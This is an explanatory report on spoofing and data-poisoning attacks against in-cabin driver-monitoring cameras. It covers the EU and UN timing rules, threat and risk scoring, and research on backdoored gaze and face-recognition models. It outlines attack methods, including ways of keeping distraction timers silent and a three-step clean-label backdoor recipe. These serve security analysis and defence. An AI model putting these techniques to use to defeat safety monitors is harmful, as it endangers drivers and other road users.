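# Data-Poisoning and Spoofing Attacks on Camera-Based Vehicle Safety Systems and Their Defences

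## How a driver monitor works and where it can be attacked

A driver monitor uses a camera in the cabin and software to estimate whether the driver is awake and watching the road. If the driver appears to be asleep or looking away, the car gives a warning. It may also limit Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise at all times. In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) trace camera-based monitors in passenger cars back to at least 2018. An early example was General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped North American highways and uses an infrared camera to check that they still watch the road.

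In July 2026, driver monitoring became compulsory for every new car in the European Union (n-tv, *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht*, 2026). The same article reported that the beeping was already annoying testers.

Makers have worked for years to prevent accidental failures of driver monitors, such as those caused by sunglasses, beards or difficult light. Deliberate deception is a different problem because an attacker can adapt to each fix. Where an attacker can target the system depends on how it turns a picture into a warning.

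### From a lit face to a gaze angle

Small infrared lamps light the driver's face and an infrared camera records it, so the monitor works day and night. In *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues used a 1280 by 800 pixel infrared camera mounted behind the steering wheel and pointed at the driver's head. The camera's sensor turns the light into a grid of brightness values, which a cable carries to a computer.

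Face-detection software then finds the part of the picture that contains the face. Another program locates facial landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The landmarks give the head pose, or how far the head turns, nods or tilts. A common method takes a generic three-dimensional model of a head and searches for the position at which its landmarks, projected onto a flat image, line up with those in the picture. The landmarks around the eyes also show how far apart the lids are. The driver is blinking if the eyes are closed for a few frames, but may be asleep if they stay closed for a second or more.

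The last measurement is gaze estimation, which computes the direction of a person's gaze, as angles, from an image of the face or eyes. Cheng and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on cars only sorted images into coarse gaze zones, such as the windscreen or a side mirror. A direction is more precise, and software can still derive the zone from it. But it is harder to estimate correctly, because the eyes take up few pixels in a cabin image and a neural network can easily miss them.

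Sunglasses or a low hat may hide the driver's eyes from the camera while leaving the head visible. The UN rules for Level 2 systems allow a monitor to fall back on head posture when it cannot determine gaze, according to Deans and colleagues. By contrast, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over the driving on motorways, will not engage unless the camera can capture the driver's eyes. This choice affects security as well as convenience, because a monitor that falls back on head posture lets someone hide their eyes and deceive a coarser measurement instead.

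Nobody writes down the rule that leads from pixels to a gaze angle. A neural network learns it from training data, which here means face pictures that each carry a label with the correct direction. To make such a set, Cheng and colleagues put numbered stickers around the inside of a car and asked 125 people to look at them in turn. Each person spoke the number aloud and held their gaze for three seconds while the camera recorded. They repeated the exercise in three postures, some of them with glasses or masks, and the team ended up with 44,705 images. The label for each is

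g = (t − o) / ‖t − o‖

where o is the position of the nose, t is the position of the sticker, and g is an arrow of length one pointing from the nose to the sticker. The stickers were outside the monitor camera's view, so the team measured them with a second, depth-sensing camera facing the other way. A transparent chessboard between the two cameras, which each photographed from its own side, linked their coordinates. Every label therefore rests on measurements that a person looking at the face picture could not check to within a few degrees.

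### From a gaze angle to a warning

A single frame of the driver looking down does not show distraction, since drivers often look at the speedometer. The monitor uses timers to turn its frame-by-frame estimates into a decision, and in Europe the law sets the timers' limits.

EU law calls this function advanced driver distraction warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) has required it in new types of cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2024 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The regulation is technology-neutral, but in practice it makes cabin cameras and sensors essential (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*).

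The details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/…* (2023), which divide the driver's surroundings into three areas:

- Area 1 covers the roof and whatever lies more than 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 is what remains below a plane sloping 30 degrees down from the driver's eyes. It takes in the lap and much of the centre console, where a driver is likely to hold or keep a phone.

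Only a gaze into Area 3 counts towards the compulsory warning, so the system does not have to warn a driver who stares out of a side window for ten seconds.

At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking into Area 3. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Both limits may be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie delegowane Komisji (UE) 2023/2590* (2023), the Polish edition of the law published that November, has the same speeds, areas and limits.

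A car at 100 km/h travels about 97 metres during 3.5 seconds of inattention, or 139 metres with the extra 1.5 seconds. It covers this distance before the warning starts, and the driver still has to look up and react.

Level 2 assistance follows a slower sequence, set out in UN Regulation 171. In the original version, which Deans and colleagues summarise, the car prompts the driver to look at the road after 5 seconds of visual disengagement and makes the prompt more insistent 3 seconds later. After another 5 seconds, it warns the driver to take control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must act as though the driver were unavailable, at the earliest 18 seconds after the driver looked away. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, adds thresholds for closed eyes in its 2026 protocol. Meeting them earns a car points but is not a legal requirement.

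| Source of the limit | Event | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction rule, from 50 km/h | Warning for gaze into Area 3 | 3.5 s | 97 m at 100 km/h |
| EU distraction rule, from 20 km/h | Warning for gaze into Area 3 | 6 s | 83 m at 50 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | Request to look at the road | 5 s | 139 m at 100 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | Instruction to take control | 13 s | 361 m at 100 km/h |
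| UN Regulation 171, original version | Earliest response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 500 m at 100 km/h |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Eye closure that counts as a microsleep | 1–2 s | 28–56 m at 100 km/h |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Eye closure that counts as sleep | 3 s or more | 83 m or more at 100 km/h |

Both sets of rules are still changing, so an assessment of a recent car needs to account for which version applied to it. The Commission has committed to adopting further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated short glances and non-visual distraction. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 183, a distraction rule based on the EU one, by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into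 force for new regulations from that session. For Level 2 systems, GlobalAutoRegs also lists a draft revision of Regulation 171, with changes to driver monitoring, that a UN working party sent to a vote in June 2026.

How the timer resets affects how easily an attacker can silence the monitor. Under the EU annexes, the timer must not reset when the driver's eyes briefly leave Area 3 and return, or when the image processing glitches. The manufacturer decides what counts as brief, but the threshold must be at least 50 milliseconds. At a plausible 30 frames a second, 3.5 seconds is 105 frames and 50 milliseconds is one or two. If the manufacturer chooses the minimum, a few false frames every three seconds may therefore be enough to keep the monitor silent. A running total is harder to reset. Euro NCAP's protocol gives credit for detecting repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second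 period.

Three other provisions in the European Commission's annexes affect security. Drivers can switch off the warning or the whole system, depending on what the maker allows, but whatever they switch off comes back on at the next start. The system must not identify the driver, so it cannot use face recognition to confirm who is driving. A lasting obstruction of the camera must trigger a failure warning, but the only case every system has to recognise is a sensor that measures no light at all. The annexes do not require the system to check that the face belongs to a living person.

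### Where an attacker can reach the chain

An attacker can target a driver monitor in four places: the scene in front of the lens, the sensor and its link to the computer, the software and messages after that link, and the training data. Spoofing means feeding a system false input that it accepts as genuine, whether at the lens, at the sensor or on the data link.

The crudest attack on the scene is a presentation attack, in which someone places something false, such as a photograph of an alert driver or a model of a face, in front of the camera. The compulsory check for a covered camera does not detect a photograph, because a photograph reflects plenty of light. The countermeasure is liveness detection, a set of checks that the camera has a living person in front of it.

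An adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output, can leave the real driver in view. For example, glasses with a printed pattern could tilt the gaze estimate upwards while looking merely ugly to a passenger. If the driver were looking 35 degrees below the horizontal, into Area 3, an upward error of just over 5 degrees would move the estimate out of that area.

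Signal injection means using light or electromagnetic signals to alter what a camera sensor records or transmits. A strong infrared source might wash out the face, or electrical interference might corrupt rows of pixels on the cable. This does not by itself make the driver look attentive, so the effect depends largely on what the monitor does when it loses the face. The EU annexes permit but do not require a failure warning for temporary, non-electrical failures. Someone with access to the wiring could also spoof the data link by replacing the live video with a recording of the same driver looking attentive.

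An attacker who targets the software or network behind the camera does not need to deceive the model. In software tampering, the attacker changes the program so that it reports an attentive driver whatever the pictures contain. In message forgery, the attacker leaves the monitor alone and sends that same report to the assistance system over the car's internal network. The report can affect braking as well as warning sounds. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol calls for collision warning and emergency braking to react at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is distracted, and a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds. A false report of attention would prevent this earlier reaction.

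Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. An attacker might relabel pictures of people looking into their laps as pictures of people watching the road. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In a set the size of Cheng and colleagues', a rate of 1 per cent would take about 447 altered images. The attacker does not have to alter them one by one. If a sticker is a metre from the driver's nose and someone shifts its stored position upwards by 10 centimetres, every label for that sticker will be wrong by almost 6 degrees, about the same error that the imaginary glasses had to cause.

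Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model produce the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, appears. A gaze model with a backdoor might measure everyone correctly except people with a certain badge on their cap, whom it always reports as watching the road. The model would still pass ordinary accuracy tests, because their images don't include the badge. In clean-label poisoning, every altered training image keeps a correct label. The attacker might add a faint pattern to pictures of people who are watching the road, and a reviewer comparing the pictures with their labels would find no mismatch.

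A poisoned model can also affect more cars than a photograph, because the fault is present in every car that uses the model. A photograph works on only one camera, and only while it stays in place.

### Cameras that face the road

Lane keeping and collision warning use outward-facing cameras, but their processing follows the same basic steps as a driver monitor's. Light reaches a sensor, a model trained on labelled pictures finds lane markings or vehicles, other software tracks them from frame to frame, and a message goes to the steering or the brakes. Signal injection, message forgery and data poisoning threaten both kinds of camera in broadly the same way, so experiments on road-facing cameras are useful evidence about attacks that nobody has yet tested on a driver monitor.

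Findings about attacks on the scene in front of a road-facing camera apply less well to driver monitors. A road-facing camera works in changing light and records markings, signs and vehicles that any stranger can alter. A cabin camera records one face at close range under its own infrared lamps, where a pattern printed in visible ink may barely show. The harm is also less direct, because wrongly classifying a driver as attentive removes a safeguard and causes harm when something else goes wrong, whereas a false lane marking can immediately change the car's path.

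The largest difference is that the person most likely to deceive a driver monitor is the driver, who has the key, sits within arm's reach of the lens and can try again every day. Early Level 2 systems checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and Deans and colleagues cite evidence of drivers subverting that check as one reason manufacturers moved to cameras. In ordinary driving, EU drivers can switch off the distraction warning, but Level 2 assistance has to monitor the driver while it is active, so the temptation to cheat is probably strongest there.

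A road-facing camera can cross-check the cabin camera by tracking the car's position in its lane. Volvo's Driver Alert Control, from 2007, inferred tiredness entirely from how the car wandered in its lane, and the DS 7 Crossback of 2018 combined lane position with an infrared camera on the driver. Deceiving only the cabin camera leaves the lane-position evidence intact. This check is weakest under Level 2 assistance, when deception is most tempting, because the system does the steering and the car's path reveals little about the driver.

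## Deciding which attacks to defend against

A manufacturer cannot defend every part of a driver monitor equally well against everyone who might interfere with it, so it has to decide which attacks matter most. The car industry usually does this through threat analysis and risk assessment, a method set out in *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021). UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval, the certification a vehicle model needs before it can be sold in many countries.

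### From assets to a risk value

The security team starts by defining the item, meaning the parts that together perform one function in the vehicle. For a driver monitor, these are the lamps, camera, cable, computer, trained model and outgoing messages. The team then lists the item's assets, or things of value, and the properties of each that need protection, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety depends mostly on the integrity of the gaze estimate, while privacy depends mostly on the confidentiality of the cabin video.

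Training data is easy to leave off the list of assets to protect. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes it among the assets of a vehicle's camera system, along with test data and the learned model. But ISO/SAE 21434 covers only the vehicle. A team may consider external systems such as back-end servers, but these are outside the standard's scope. A labelling contractor's computers are presumably outside it too, even though they help to produce the model that ends up in the car. The second edition will still exclude external systems. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status*, expected work on it to begin in 2026 and take at least three years.

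The next step is to identify damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for road users. For a driver monitor, one damage scenario is that the driver falls asleep, Level 2 assistance keeps steering, and the car hits a stationary lorry. A threat scenario is a potential cause of the damage, in this case that someone falsifies the gaze estimate. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives a braking example in which the damage is a collision after the car brakes hard for no reason, and the threat is forged messages to the brake controller.

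An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that carries out a threat. A single threat can have several paths. For example, an attacker can falsify the same gaze estimate with a false face, a forged video or a backdoor, though these require very different work.

The team rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, money, operation and privacy separately. It also rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the team can use the rating of the easiest. A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example:

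| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. If it shares a risk, or accepts one based on an assumption, it records the reason so that someone can later check whether the assumption still holds.

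### Three ways to rate feasibility

The standard leaves the choice of feasibility method open and gives three examples. The most detailed one scores the effort an attack takes on five factors and adds up the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
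| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A low total means the attack is easy. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The simplest method looks only at how close the attacker has to get. Attacks over a network get a high rating and attacks that need physical access get a very low one. The remaining method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to rate security flaws:

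E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's distance, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether another person has to take part. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that V is 0.20 for any physical attack. Even with the other three at their maximum, E is only 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91, which is rated very low because that rating covers everything up to 1.05.

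Breier and Hou wrote about attacks on chips, but the result is worse for driver monitors, because the most likely attacker is the driver. Two of the three example methods would give the driver's attack the lowest feasibility rating, however easy it was.

### Who might attack

According to *threat analyses and risk assessment in practice tara*, by the certification company UL, the standard disregards the intruder's motives and focuses on what is technically possible. Considering who the attackers are is still useful, because their access largely determines the points for window of opportunity, and their motives indicate which attacks people will try.

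**The driver** has unlimited access and wants to get fewer warnings or do something other than watch the road. The attack can cost almost nothing. Pakistan Today's *Tesla Driver Monitoring Workaround* (2026) relayed reports that some owners in China were deceiving the cabin monitor while using driving assistance. Each driver affects one car, but a trick that works can spread online to many other drivers.

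**A stranger outside the car** may want to cause harm or gain a reputation as a hacker. Breier and Hou assume that an unauthorised person gets minutes to hours with someone else's vehicle, and they give this access the full 10 points for difficulty. An attacker at the roadside doesn't need to get in. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, surveyed attacks on road-facing sensors and assumed that the attacker needs to know something about the sensor hardware but nothing about the model that processes its data. A cabin camera is a poor target for such a person because it faces inwards, the car is usually moving, and silencing the monitor matters only if the driver is inattentive. The attacker would probably affect only one car at a time.

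**A car thief** gains little by deceiving the monitor, since EU rules forbid it to identify the driver. **A data snoop** who wants to know where a person goes, and with whom, may well want the video. The snoop might take it from a computer in a scrapped car, which costs little and exposes one household, or break into a server that holds recordings from a whole fleet. EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, scored privacy damage from 0 to 4, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that it gave 3 to tracking one driver and 4 to tracking several.

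**A supplier or data labeller** handles the training pictures as part of the job, so can tamper with them without breaking in. The motive could be payment from someone else, sabotage for a competitor, or a grudge. The attack needs only an ordinary computer, so the main obstacles are the skill required and the risk of discovery. It would affect the whole fleet.

**An insider** at the manufacturer may not need to tamper with training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that privileged access allows someone to change stored data, model parameters, software or configurations directly. A disgruntled engineer could replace the finished model just before release. This takes little money but carries a high personal risk, because few people have that access and logs may show who used it. The attack would again affect the whole fleet.

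### Three threats compared

This example uses an imaginary car with Level 2 assistance and a driver monitor that has no liveness detection. The camera link has no protection against forgery, and the manufacturer bought part of its training data from a contractor. The scores below are illustrative judgements about this car, and a real team would replace them with its own. The damage scenario for every attack is a fatal crash while the driver is asleep and the monitor reports that the driver is attentive.

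| | False face before the camera | Forged video on the camera link | Backdoor through purchased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Driver | Driver with technical skills | Data labeller |
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
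| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total points | 0 | 14 | 24 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Low |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Risk value | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cars that one success can reach | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The false face scores zero because the driver needs no skill, no special equipment and nobody's permission. Forging the video takes an expert who can work out the signal format and build something to imitate it. The format may be a trade secret, but it is listed in the table as public knowledge. Breier and Hou recommend treating such information as public unless there is evidence that an attacker could not recover it from a second-hand unit.

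The backdoor attack scores one point for access because the labeller already has the pictures on screen. Most of its points come from time, since the labeller has to design a trigger, try it on a substitute model and get the pictures past the buyer's checks. It scores only 3 for expertise because the techniques are public. *SecureGaze* (2025), a study of defences for gaze estimation, tested six kinds of backdoor attack on gaze models, including some triggered by physical objects. These results make the attack credible, although planting a backdoor in a laboratory model is easier than getting one through a carmaker's purchasing and testing.

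These totals can drop sharply when an attack becomes easier to repeat. If someone starts selling a ready-made device for forging the video, the next driver needs neither the month nor the expertise, so the total falls from 14 to 4 and the risk value rises to 5. If a labeller can follow a published recipe and finish within a month, the backdoor's total falls from 24 to 11, and its risk value is also 5. All three threats would then have the same risk value, and the matrix could no longer be used to rank them. Breier and Hou found a similar drop in hardware attacks, scoring one at 27 points for the first person to attempt it and 11 for a follower with unlimited access. They recommend rating for the follower because cars stay on the road for well over a decade.

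The result also depends on the points table. EVITA gave 10 points for an attack lasting up to six months, where ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. Using EVITA's figure lowers the backdoor's total to 17 points, which is medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

Rating by distance alone reverses the order. The false face and the forged video both need physical access, so their feasibility is very low and their risk value is 2. A labeller who submits work over the internet could count as a network attacker, with high feasibility and a risk value of 5. A team that used only this method might wrongly conclude that drivers are harmless. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) rates its example by both distance and points, which at least makes such disagreements visible.

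The points method is also not well suited to these attacks. Breier and Hou warn that sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation need their own interpretation of feasibility, and there is no agreed one for either.

### When one model goes into a million cars

The risk matrix doesn't account for the number of cars affected. A single fatal crash already gets the highest impact rating, so the backdoor stays at 3 whether the model runs in one car or a million.

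EVITA's safety scale rates life-threatening or fatal injuries 3 if they occur in one vehicle and 4 if they occur in several, so the backdoor would score higher than the other two threats. Breier and Hou leave scale out of the impact rating and treat it as a separate property called leverage. For a severe impact confined to one car, they would accept a supplier's summary of its test results. If a whole fleet shares the weakness, they want test results that the manufacturer can examine itself. They designed this rule for hardware attacks and explicitly excluded supply-chain manipulation, but the reasoning applies well enough to a shared model.

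If the manufacturer ranks the threats by how many cars one success can reach, the backdoor moves from last place to first. Whether it also causes more harm overall depends on how common the trigger is. If one driver in a thousand uses a false face, 1,000 cars in a million are affected. If the trigger is an everyday item that one driver in a hundred happens to wear, a successful backdoor would make the monitor fail for 10,000 drivers, none of whom had chosen to deceive it. Measured by affected cars, the backdoor is then the bigger problem if its chance of success is above 1,000 / 10,000, or 10 per cent. If one driver in ten wears the item, the threshold drops to 1 per cent. If the trigger is a unique object that only the attacker owns, hardly any cars are affected until the attacker hands out copies.

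The manufacturer cannot calculate a definitive ranking of threats because it does not know which trigger an attacker would choose, but it can compare costs. If a million cars share the model, screening that costs a million euros adds one euro per car, so it may be worth buying even for a threat ranked last in the matrix.

A manufacturer might reduce the risk from the forged video by adding a message authentication code, a short tag that shows the video came from the real camera and that nobody changed it. If extracting the secret key used to make the tag took an expert up to six months, the total would rise from 14 to 27 and the risk value would fall from 4 to 2. Under Breier and Hou's rules, however, a design document is not enough to justify the lower value, and the attack keeps its easy rating until somebody produces evidence of how well the protection resists it.

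### Misuse or attack?

The false face has the highest risk value in the table, but it is the threat most likely to have no team responsible for it.

Carmakers usually separate safety from security. The safety team works with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. The final draft, listed by the Danish standards body as *Road vehicles*, gave the example of fooling the check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Putting a false face in front of the camera is the obvious equivalent, so a safety engineer can reasonably send the problem to the security team.

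A security engineer can just as reasonably send the problem back, because ISO/SAE 21434 describes its analysis as a study of adversaries "with malicious intent", and a driver who is tired of the beeping is hardly malicious. The standard also lists misuse, along with poor user training, as an example of a weakness in an operating procedure, which suggests that the owner's manual should address it.

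The security engineer is arguably wrong. The standard formally defines an attacker as anyone who carries out an attack path. The path only has to be deliberate, and the definition does not mention malice. Breier and Hou add that owners who attack their own vehicles seem out of scope only until the damage affects other people, and their examples include a disabled safety monitor. A sleeping driver endangers passengers and other people on the road.

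The safety team can decline the false-face case more easily under the 2022 safety standard than under its forerunner. The forerunner defined feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation" (ISO, 2019). A false face arguably alters nothing, because the camera, the software and the timers all operate as designed. Under the 2022 wording, the test is whether a deliberate action clearly violates the system's intended use, and putting a false face in front of the camera does.

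Regulators have not adopted the same boundary. Paragraph 5.1.3 of UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver and unauthorised modification of hardware or software. A false face modifies neither hardware nor software, so the paragraph can cover it only as misuse. That misuse is hard to call unforeseeable, because news reports have described drivers doing it. A manufacturer could therefore follow the safety standard, exclude the false face as feature abuse and still fail to comply with the regulation.

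China has taken a similar approach. The September 2025 draft of its Level 2 standard, MIIT's *Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025), required designs to cope effectively with reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also required the car to check both the driver's hands and gaze whenever assistance was active above 10 km/h. According to Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026), the final standard takes effect on 1 January 2027.

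The label matters because it leads engineers to different remedies. Work on misuse tends to assume that the driver is confused. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, describe foreseeable misuse as the driver misinterpreting what the system is for. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) therefore tries to prevent it with unambiguous information about what the system is doing. This is a sensible remedy for a driver who thinks the car can drive itself, but it does not stop one who understands the monitor well enough to spoof it.

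A stronger safety remedy is to restrict the function. CariCarz (2025) reported that the Chinese draft would have temporarily locked repeat offenders out of the assistance. But a lockout depends on counting how often the monitor detects the driver looking away or letting go of the wheel. If the deception succeeds, the camera records no offences and the driver is not locked out.

Engineers who treat the false face as an attack add liveness detection, check the camera against other sensors such as those in the steering wheel, and have testers look for a new trick each time the engineers block an old one. They also watch for tricks that appear after the car goes on sale.

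Honest drivers have to pass the same checks, and some will fail. If liveness detection wrongly rejects one trip in a thousand, a million cars making two trips a day will produce 2,000 false rejections daily. Some of those drivers will have unusual glasses or a facial injury, and others will be sitting in bad light. Security engineers can measure how many fakes get through, but deciding what the car should do when it suspects one is a safety question. Switching off the steering abruptly could cause the crash that the monitor is meant to prevent. The security and safety teams should probably both list driver deception in their files, with one named person responsible for it. The security team would rate and test the attack, and the safety team would choose the car's response.

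## How poisoned training data plants a hidden fault

Some data poisoning makes the model worse at everything. For example, an attacker might give thousands of face pictures random gaze labels. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) considers a model poisoned this way unlikely to reach production, because its performance drops too much. The review rates a backdoor as more severe, because accuracy on ordinary pictures stays high and the model's maker doesn't know the trigger.

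The sticker with the wrong stored position, described earlier, fits neither description well, because it has no trigger and doesn't make the model worse in general. If the maker's test pictures come from the same recording sessions, their labels contain the same wrong position, and the model scores well for reproducing the error. An accuracy test can't reveal an error that is also in the test labels.

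### The backdoor condition

A gaze model is a function f that takes a face picture x and returns a direction. Let y be the true direction and y* the direction the attacker wants the model to report. Let A be the trigger function, meaning whatever puts the trigger into the picture, such as adding a badge to the person's cap. The attacker wants a model that satisfies two conditions, each to within the model's usual error:

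f(x) = y for normal pictures

f(A(x)) = y* for pictures with the trigger

The attacker doesn't need to touch the training program to get this. As *SecureGaze* describes it, training adjusts the network to make the total gap between its outputs and the labels as small as possible. If some of the pictures are poisoned, that total has two parts:

L = Σ |f(x) − y| over the normal pictures + Σ |f(A(x)) − y*| over the poisoned pictures

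The training program treats both parts alike. A large enough network can make both small, because the trigger appears in only one of the two groups of pictures. The network therefore learns the attacker's rule the same way it learns everything else.

An ordinary accuracy test runs the model on pictures it has not trained on and averages the angle between f(x) and y. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the test measures only the first condition. Even a few pictures with the trigger would hardly help reveal the fault. If one test picture in a thousand contains it, and the model is wrong by 35 degrees on those pictures and by 4 degrees on the rest, the average error rises from 4 degrees to about 4.03, which is too small a change for anyone to investigate.

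### A piece of tape on the face

*SecureGaze* showed that a physical object can trigger a backdoor in a gaze model. The training pictures came from GazeCapture, a public collection of 2.5 million images of more than 1,450 people, taken with the front cameras of smartphones. The researchers drew a white square on some of the faces and changed the labels of those pictures to the target direction, zero degrees horizontally and vertically. They then trained a model on the resulting data.

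Four people sat in turn at a desktop computer with a 24-inch monitor. A red square appeared for two seconds in each corner of the screen, in clockwise order, and they followed it with their eyes while a webcam recorded their faces at 25 frames a second. They did this with and without a piece of white paper tape on the face. The team measured the attack error, the angle between the gaze direction the model output and the one the attacker wanted.

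| Average attack error | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tape | 1.71° | 1.07° | 0.98° | 1.17° |
| Without the tape | 17.1° | 18.9° | 11.2° | 9.77° |

The large angles in the bottom row indicate that the model was working, because the participants were looking at the corners of the screen and the model's gaze estimates formed four separate clusters, one for each corner. With the tape on, the estimates clustered around the target wherever the person looked. The training images contained only drawn squares, not real tape, so the attacker needed no photographs of people wearing the trigger.

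An error below 2 degrees would be small enough to deceive a driver monitor. If the attacker's target were the road straight ahead, an estimate within 2 degrees of it would fall far outside Area 3, the only area that counts towards the European distraction warning.

But this test used a small sample of four people and a desktop webcam in ordinary light, with no car or infrared camera. Under a cabin camera's infrared lamps, the same trigger might stand out less, or more. The tape also had to move the estimate by less than 20 degrees on average, whereas a driver looking into their lap may be looking 35 degrees below the road. Larger shifts seem possible, at least with digital triggers. On XGaze, a dataset with a wider range of head positions, the team's backdoored models were wrong by 44.5 degrees on average when the trigger was present, and their estimates were within 1.24 degrees of the attacker's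 target.

### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

The tape attack relied on false labels. A reviewer might have caught the attack by noticing a face turned towards the corner of a phone but labelled as facing straight ahead.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used glasses to trigger a backdoor in face recognition. They added 57 pictures of people with digitally drawn glasses, all labelled with the same wrong name, to a training set of about 600,000. The model then gave that name to around 90 per cent of faces with the same glasses drawn on. Its accuracy on normal pictures stayed between 97.5 and 98 per cent, compared with 97.83 per cent without poisoning. A different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor, so a tester who tried a few pairs at random would have missed it. Real glasses were less reliable than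 drawn ones. Of five people who wore the trigger sunglasses, two fooled the model in every photograph after 40 poisoned images were added to the training set, while the other three still failed to fool it in some photographs after 200 were added.

Clean-label poisoning removes the mismatch between picture and label. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, went further and removed the trigger from the training pictures as well. In their scenario an employee wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for the chief executive whenever they wear a particular pair of sunglasses. The attack works roughly like this:

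1. The attacker takes photographs of the employee in the sunglasses and calculates how a model's internal settings would change if it trained on them under the executive's name.
2. The attacker slightly alters real photographs of the executive until training on those would change the settings in nearly the same direction.
3. The altered photographs go into the training set with the executive's name on them, which is correct.

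No picture in the training set shows the employee in the sunglasses, and every label is correct. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. A variant skips calculating the model's changes and instead alters the executive's photographs so that the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of the employee in sunglasses.

Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven physical accessories and added pictures of 90 public figures, so the model had 100 people to tell apart. They poisoned 30 images (0.29 per cent of the training set) for the sunglasses attack and 26 (0.26 per cent) for the fake beard attack. When the victim retrained the whole network, the two best versions of the attack succeeded on about 99 per cent of the sunglasses photographs and all the beard photographs. A third version succeeded on 66 per cent of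 the sunglasses photographs. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than 2 per cent.

These success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tested the attack on all the trigger photographs, including the half used to make the poison. The attacker also needs to know the design of the victim's network. In a similar test on animal pictures, poison made for one network design worked at most 2.4 per cent of the time on another. Making it for four designs at once raised success to between 37 and 94 per cent, so keeping the design secret gives little protection if the attacker can guess a shortlist.

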